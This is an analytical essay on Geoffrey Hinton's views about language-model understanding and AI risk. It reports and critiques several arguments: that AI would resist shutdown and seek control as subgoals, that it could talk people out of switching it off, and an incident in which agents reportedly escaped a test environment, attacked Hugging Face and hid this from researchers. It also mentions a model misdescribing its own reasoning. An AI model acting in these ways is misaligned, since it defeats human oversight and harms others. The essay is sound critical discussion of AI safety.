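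They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

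Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer it with sensible advice. Their answers count against the prediction that a system trained on form would eventually be exposed by its replies, at least in conversations like this one. They don't refute the argument about meaning, because the chatbots were trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including plenty of text about bears. But if no behaviour could count against that argument, it depends on its definition as much as Hinton's argument depends on his.

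Hinton didn't mention the octopus in London. The closest he came to answering it was to say that a model can learn a great deal from language alone, and that GPT-4 had grasped some spatial facts before it could process images. He agreed that a model would learn more easily, and from less text, if it could also see things and pick them up. The argument about pure form no longer fits current models exactly, because they also train on images, and developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which carry some information about what users wanted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects more broadly that people build their mental models through lived experience and language models don't (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

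Hinton was much ruder about another linguist, Noam Chomsky. He summarised Chomsky's view as saying that nobody can learn anything as complicated as language unless it is already wired in, and called this "now clearly nonsense", though he accepted that the brain has a lot of innate structure. His 2011 text model is a fair test of this view, since it learned to write mostly grammatical English with no grammar built in. Each of its training texts held very roughly 17 million words, which a child might hear in a few years. But the text it wrote made little sense, and the models that do write sensibly have read trillions of words, many thousands of times what any child hears. So Hinton is right that a network can learn grammar from data without inborn rules, but this doesn't settle Chomsky's question, which is whether a child could do so from what children hear. Hinton could answer that children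 also see and touch things, but it remains to be shown that this makes up for hearing so many fewer words.

### Two studies from 2025

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked for intermediate steps inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a more readable imitation of the model with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They traced how the features influence one another, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the real model.

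For example, they gave it the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, or worked it out by way of Texas. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route.

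They then gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and it wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

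A network can therefore plan ahead even though it is trained mainly to predict one word at a time. This supports Hinton's claim that prediction can produce some reasoning, and it rules out the idea that the network is just a table of word triples. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they presented the successes. The model's explanation of how it worked was also unreliable. When it added 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the total and worked out the last digit separately. When it was asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

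The other study found a gap between knowing a definition and using it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to judge whether examples fitted a concept, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

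| Task, after a correct definition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Judging examples | 55% of the rate expected from guessing |
| Producing examples | 40% |
| Editing examples | 40% |

The models were wrong on about 28% of the questions in the first task, where guessing would be wrong on half. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

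Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because a person who can define a concept properly can nearly always use it. If models fail in ways that people don't, passing such an exam reveals much less about a model. The assumption about people is a bit generous, since students can sometimes define a concept they can't use. The seven models are also old by late 2026 standards, so the failure rates may be out of date.

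Together, the two studies give more support to the claim that models understand some things than to the claim that they understand as people do. One model planned its rhymes a line ahead, while another could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it. That failure would be a good reason to doubt that a person understood the definition, but a model's separate abilities may have developed to different degrees, and a test of one is a poor guide to the others.

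### Learning from a bad teacher

Hellermark suggested that models might need something like AlphaGo's practice against itself to get beyond human knowledge. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hinton agreed that this might be a missing component but said it wasn't entirely necessary. He recalled training a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half the answers in its training data wrong, and its error rate still fell to 5% or less. He said smart students end up smarter than their advisers in the same way.

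The published result is better than Hinton remembered. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, changed the labels once, before training, so that the network couldn't average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels.

| Share of training labels that were wrong | Error on new digits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

Arithmetic explains most of how a network can learn the right answer from wrong labels. If half the images of a 3 are labelled "3" and the rest are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each wrong label gets about 5.6% of the images. The correct label is therefore nine times as common as any other. Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct one appears on 20% of the images and each wrong one on about 8.9%. A network that learns what images of a 3 have in common will also learn that "3"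 is their most frequent label.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went further and added 100 randomly labelled images of digits for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by chance, so the correct digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong one about 9.9%. Their best network still got over 90% of new digits right. When the errors favoured some wrong digits over others, networks still learned well until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

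Systematic errors are different because they repeat the same mistake. If a teacher labels every 4 as a 9 but gets every other digit right, only about a tenth of the labels are wrong, but the network will learn to call every 4 a 9, and its error on new digits will be about 10%. This teacher is right far more often than one who errs at random half the time, but produces a much worse student. Guan and colleagues write that the network can outdo its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random."

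An adviser's errors usually aren't random. When Hinton believed that the brain was a Boltzmann machine, he presumably told all his students the same thing. A student corrects such a mistake by comparing it with other evidence, which the digit network didn't have. The experiment is still relevant to language models, because careless errors on the internet should largely cancel out, though widely shared misconceptions won't. Even when errors do cancel, the network only recovers the answer that was already most common in its data, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover something nobody knew.

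The rest of the same paper describes a more realistic way to learn from fallible experts. The researchers had photographs of eyes that doctors had graded for diabetic damage, and two doctors agreed only 55% of the time. Training one network to predict each doctor's opinion separately, then averaging the predictions, cut the error from 23.8% to 21.9%. Learning how much weight to give each doctor cut it to 20.6%. Keeping track of which doctor gave each grade therefore improved the results, much as knowing an adviser's weaknesses helps a student.

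### Two forecasts

Hinton also told Hellermark that models would "have to start training their raw intuitions" by reasoning, and used AlphaGo to explain this. The program has a network that estimates the chance of winning from a position without looking ahead. Suppose it estimates 60%, but playing out possible continuations suggests 40%. Training then moves the network's estimate towards 40%. The program gets new training data from its own reasoning, so it can go beyond the human games it began with.

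This was a good forecast. In September 2024, five months after the interview, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this training, a model writes out its reasoning, and its weights change to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. Hinton also expected models to get better at reasoning simply by growing, but much of the later improvement came from the new training. Hellermark deserves some credit too, because he brought up reinforcement learning first.

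In May 2026, Hinton gave Hellermark a more general version of the idea. According to Lichtenberg, he said that when a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, the contradiction provides a training signal without new data. He thought models could become "hugely smarter" this way.

A contradiction shows that at least one of a model's beliefs is wrong, but not which one. If a model is 90% sure of A and 90% sure that A implies B, it should be at least 80% sure of B. If it gives B only 20%, raising that to 80% removes the contradiction, but so does lowering each of the other two to 60%. In Go, the rules settle who won, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof. Most questions about history or politics have no comparable check, so a model could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

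Hinton expected GPT-4's larger successors to be "even more creative than people", and cited AlphaGo's move 37, which experts took for a mistake until they saw it was brilliant. On the morning of the 2026 conversation, an AI system had proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. The proof is close to what Hinton meant by creativity, which is seeing a connection between things that look unrelated. He predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within ten years.

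The proof supports Hinton's forecast and fits his explanation of why mathematics suits AI. According to Lichtenberg, he said that in a closed system a program can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. Many other creative tasks can't be checked this way, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them. Hinton expected AI to take longer to match Albert Einstein, perhaps more than the next few years but within about 20.

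## Why Hinton came to worry about AI

### What he told Hellermark

Hellermark asked whether Hinton used to think about what AI might do for education or medicine. Hinton said that scientists ought to help society, but that they do their best research out of curiosity. He had wanted to know how the brain learns and had "sort of failed", but produced some useful engineering as a side effect. He realised only "much more recently" that AI could do a lot of harm as well as good. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), Hinton used to explain his work by quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He no longer says this and partly regrets his life's work.

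In London, Hinton said he feared that "bad actors" would use AI for killer robots, manipulating public opinion and mass surveillance. Sana's transcript gives his examples of bad actors as "Putin or Z or Trump", where "Z" is presumably Xi Jinping. He did not mention on the recording that AI itself might take control, though he had done so six months earlier on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. According to Fortune (2023), he said on the programme that AI systems might one day write code to modify themselves. He also expected them to be able to talk people out of switching them off, because they would have learned from every novel and all of Machiavelli.

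By then Hinton had left Google and begun what *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) calls a campaign to convince governments, corporations and citizens. He hadn't signed the best-known appeal of 2023, a March open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most powerful work for six months. He told Hellermark that he had thought a pause "was never going to happen", but that maybe he should have signed anyway, because asking for something you can't get can make a political point. He still expected no slowdown, since China and the United States were racing and neither would stop.

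Hinton didn't connect these worries with his advice to focus almost entirely on large models, though the two seem at odds. Hellermark had asked only whether researchers should spread their efforts over more ideas, and Hinton answered as a scientist judging which approach worked best.

### Mortal computation

The idea that most alarmed Hinton comes up in the interview as a point about hardware. In his last couple of years at Google, he tried without success to find a way to run language models on analogue chips, which compute with continuously varying physical quantities such as voltages. He hoped to cut the power needed from something like a megawatt to the roughly 30 watts a brain uses, a reduction by a factor of about 33,000.

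No two analogue chips are exactly alike, so each has to learn weights that suit its own quirks. Suppose a connection should have a strength of 1, but a faulty part on one chip multiplies everything by 1.25. That chip learns a weight of 0.8, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the same weight is copied to a second chip, where the part multiplies by 0.75, the strength is 0.6. Over millions of connections, such errors would ruin the network. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what a chip has learned dies with the chip. The same is true of the weights in his brain. "When I die, those weights are useless," he told Hellermark.

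Mortal systems can still pass on knowledge by distillation, in which one network, or person, learns to imitate another's outputs. A teacher says a sentence, and the student changes the connections in her brain so that she would be more likely to say the same thing. Hinton considers this very inefficient. Two artificial networks can do it better, because the student can copy the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word instead of only the word the teacher picks.

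Identical digital copies of a network can also learn from each other through weight sharing. Suppose two copies start with a weight of 0.5. One trains on chemistry, and its learning step would raise the weight by 0.02. The other trains on law, and its step would lower the weight by 0.01. If both copies apply both changes, they arrive at 0.51. For a single step, one copy would get the same result by adding up its errors on both texts, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In this way, a thousand copies can each train on a different text, and every copy ends up with what all of them learned.

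A rough calculation shows how much faster this is than talking. Hinton told *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, that makes 16 trillion bits. His 2011 text network needed 1.6 bits per character on Wikipedia, so a 120-character sentence carries about 190 bits. Matching the weights would take about 84 billion sentences, and a person saying one every five seconds, without sleep, would need over 13,000 years.

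The comparison is unfair to people, because much of what the weights contain is neither new nor useful, and a good sentence can lead a listener to reorganize a lot of what she already knows. But even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, conveying those bits in speech would still take 13 years.

### From sharing knowledge to losing control

Hinton told Hellermark that digital systems are "far superior to us in being able to share knowledge", but did not elaborate. According to Kalvapalle (2024), he said after his Nobel lecture in Stockholm in December 2024 that this advantage had led him to think digital intelligence was probably "a better form of intelligence" than ours. "That's what got me so worried," he added.

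In 2023 he made a related argument. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as the chatbots he was describing, yet he thought the chatbots probably held much more knowledge. If so, they stored far more per connection. This is a fair point about storage, but those models were also trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Digital systems are clearly better at accumulating and sharing knowledge. Whether they are better at learning from limited experience is a separate question, and "a better form of intelligence" covers both abilities.

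Greater intelligence isn't dangerous by itself, and Hinton doesn't explain in the Sana interview why it would be. He gave his clearest explanation in a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic*, described in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). People give an AI system a goal, and the system works out subgoals to achieve it. Staying switched on is a useful subgoal, since a system that is switched off can't achieve anything. Control over people and resources is useful too, whatever the original goal was. Hinton said that a system far more intelligent than people would often "take control away from us" simply to get things done.

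Hinton gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't want it to get rid of them.

The example also gives a reason to worry less, because the smarter system is the safer one. Hinton answers that understanding what people want differs from caring about it. He said more intelligence might make us safer if an AI's main concern were our well-being, but at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

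The last step in the argument is that nobody knows how to prevent this, and some of the people building the systems agree. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent AI under human control.

The subgoal step looks the weakest, because it shows that control would be useful to a system but not that the system would pursue it. Control of the railways would be useful to passengers, but they don't attempt it, partly because they would fail and partly because they care about other things. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives. Hinton's subgoal argument addresses the first point,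 since it requires only that the system have a goal. The second is harder to answer, because if developers could reliably make an AI care about staying within limits, control would stop being an attractive subgoal.

Hinton's best evidence that they can't yet do so is an incident from July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton pointed out that their instructions were to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out for themselves how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. The attack makes it hard to argue that systems will respect limits just because their developers intended them to. It is weaker evidence for the larger fear, because agents that break rules to finish a task haven't tried to take lasting control of anything.

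### Making AI that cares

Since 2025, Hinton has put most of his hopes into changing what AI systems care about. That August, he said that companies should give them "maternal instincts", so that they would want to protect people. TIME's *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), an opinion piece, presents the same idea as a choice between the usual model, in which AI is an intelligent assistant, and one in which AI is a mother and we are the baby. The second model is appealing because a baby is about the only creature that reliably gets its way with something far more capable than itself.

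Hinton discussed this with Hellermark in May 2026, at Sana's summit in New York. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton said that everybody was pursuing more intelligence, although there is a lot more to a being than that. He said developers should be making "beings that care about us". He thought this was still possible, but that nobody was putting much effort into it.

Hinton attributed the danger to competition. He argued that humans are loyal to their own group and can be "extremely nasty" to others because they descend from bands of apes that fought one another. Companies racing to build the most capable AI are now setting up a similar contest, and he doubted that it would produce anything nice to us. The comparison leaves out customers, who don't want to buy a hostile product. But the market may only select for AI that is pleasant to use, since an AI can please its users without caring what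 happens to them.

Hinton suggested that developers choose training data more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He also said that someone interested in the future of humanity, rather than in stock options, would place "lots and lots of bets" in the hope of developing better beings, instead of doubling down on one huge computer. In 2024 he had been content for most of the field to make the same bet.

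Hinton himself has raised the most serious difficulty with the plan. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a drive to protect people would last in systems that can surpass us and change their own code. We can hope it would, because a system that cared about us would have a motive to leave that part of itself alone, just as a mother who loves her child wouldn't take a pill that made her stop. A bigger problem is that the system could lose the drive by accident. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping it intact, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites.

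### Brakes and steering

In December 2024, Hinton compared AI with the early days of climate change. He said scientists should first agree on what causes the problem and how to fix it, then get politicians to act, but "we haven't finished the first thing yet." But in September 2026, after addressing a closed briefing for US senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

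Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models. According to Ma, a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that checks whether medicines are safe, resonated with the senators. As 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) describes the proposal in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), developers would need good evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas companies now tend to release models first and fix problems later. In that interview, from October, Hinton thought there might be one or two years left to prepare, partly because AI had begun to help develop its successors. In 2024 he had told Hellermark that AI assistants would make AI research "a lot more efficient", and he seemed then to regard that simply as good news.

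Approval before release would not cover attacks that begin in a test environment, as the Hugging Face attack did. A letter that Hinton signed on 13 October 2026 comes closer to dealing with this. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record containment failures.

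Hinton's view on slowing AI down has changed less than all this activity suggests. He still thinks that nobody can really stop AI, and he values its uses in medicine and science too much to want to. When several leading companies backed a slowdown in 2026, he called it better than nothing but not good enough. He told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But he has become more willing to ask anyway. He had told Hellermark, "It's often good to ask for things you know you can't get", and he seems to have followed that advice when he signed the October letter.

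On 3 November, Hinton warned in the *Guardian* that AI could tear society apart, according to 新浪网 (Sina), in *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026). On 20 November, he told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming. He was also pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. People could still respond after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that "you don't get a second chance" after an AI takeover, which he fears more.

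### What are the odds?

In the 2024 interview, Hinton gave Hellermark no figure for the risk. The figures attributed to him in reports since then, and in one looking back to 2023, refer to different events and periods.

| When | Figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophic consequences for humanity | none given | 凤凰网 |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | "eventually" | CBS News |
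| June 2026 | 10–20% | extinction | 30 years | Lichtenberg |
| 9 September 2026 | 10% | extinction | none given | Chivers |
| 13 October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "coming decades" | Constantin |
| 21 October 2026 | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | none given | Alpañés |

The first figure comes from 凤凰网 (ifeng)'s *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), and the second from CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. If the chance of a takeover were 15%, and one takeover in three led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be 5%. The period also matters, since a 10% risk over ten years is about twice as high per year as a 15% risk over thirty. Lichtenberg gives "within 30 years" in his own summary and doesn't quote Hinton saying it.

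Hinton made his clearest statement about extinction on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, shortly after Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that he thought nobody knew how to estimate the risk, and that putting it at only 1% would be silly. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come in ten or less.

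Six weeks later, the Spanish newspaper *El País* ran Alpañés's interview under a headline in which Hinton says he is not a doomer and thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will destroy us. This contradicts what he had told the BBC, and it appeared eight days after he had used a 10% risk to explain his position to the *Guardian*. The headline doesn't include a time frame. He may have been answering a narrower question, or something may have gone wrong in translation or editing. Without his full answer, the 1% figure shows that the reports conflict, but it is poor evidence that he changed his mind.

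Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects all of these numbers. In September 2026 he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," and called the 10–20% figure "not grounded on science". The claim about Hinton's predictions is false, since his 2024 forecast about reasoning came true within months. But the criticism of the 10–20% figure is fair, and Hinton had more or less conceded it earlier that month, when he told the BBC that nobody knew how to make a reasonable estimate.

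Hinton replied to Huang that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. The argument would work nearly as well at 1%, since a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the exact number matters less than the headlines suggest. But a bus passenger can usually take the next one, while someone with a grave illness might accept an operation with a 10% risk of death, and Hinton himself expects AI to bring great advances in medicine. His comparison is fairest as an argument for making AI safer before releasing it. Huang would partly agree, since he said in the same interview that AI laboratories without control of their systems shouldn't release them.

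### Feelings in machines

Hinton now calls AI systems "alien beings". Gary Marcus objected to the word soon after the New York summit. "LLM researchers are NOT creating beings," he wrote. He thinks they are creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. As Lichtenberg summarises the argument behind this, consciousness depends on internal states, so nobody can infer it from a model saying what a person would say.

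Hinton had given Hellermark a theory of feelings that bears on this, though part of the discussion seems to be missing from the recording. He argued that when someone says "I feel like punching Gary on the nose", they mean that they would punch Gary if their frontal lobes weren't holding them back. They aren't describing an object on an inner stage that only they can see. Hinton said he often feels like this himself, and though he gave no surname, he probably meant Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks for years. On this account, a feeling is an action that someone would perform if it weren't for constraints, and there is no reason why a machine couldn't have one.

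Hinton claimed to have seen a robot have an emotion in Edinburgh in 1973. The robot had two grippers and could assemble a toy car if the parts were laid out separately on green felt (the transcript has "belt"). When someone put the parts in a pile, its vision system couldn't make sense of them, so it whacked the pile, scattered the parts, and then put the car together. Hinton said that if a person did this, we would call it being cross.

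The story about the robot is a good one, but it is a poor example of a feeling. Hinton defines a feeling as an action that something holds back, and the robot went ahead and hit the pile. Hitting the pile was also a sensible way to get a clearer view, and an engineer could have programmed the robot to do it without thinking about anger.

The definition is better than the example, and Marcus's objection doesn't fully address it. The definition concerns what a system would do if something inside it changed, so a transcript of what the system says can't settle whether the system meets it. Researchers could look for a suppressed action inside a language model, remove whatever suppresses it, and see what happens, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. If the model then performed the action, Hinton would say it had had a feeling. Marcus could reply that the experiment reveals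 a blocked action and leaves open whether the model felt anything. Many people would agree with him, because being angry seems to involve more than being about to hit someone.

Much of the urgency could remain even if Hinton is wrong that AIs are beings, although Lichtenberg writes that it would disappear. The argument about subgoals applies to any system that pursues goals effectively, and a chess program can take its opponent's queen without wanting anything. Even the proposal to make AI care about us could succeed with a system that dependably protects people but feels nothing.

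The question matters more for how people ought to treat AI, where Hinton's position is less bold than his theory. He told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that most people don't understand what consciousness is, yet are confident that AI lacks it. But according to 凤凰网, when the conversation turned to Anthropic's discussions with philosophers about whether AI deserves moral concern, he said that talking about obligations to these aliens loses an audience, and that he would rather be selfish and choose humans.
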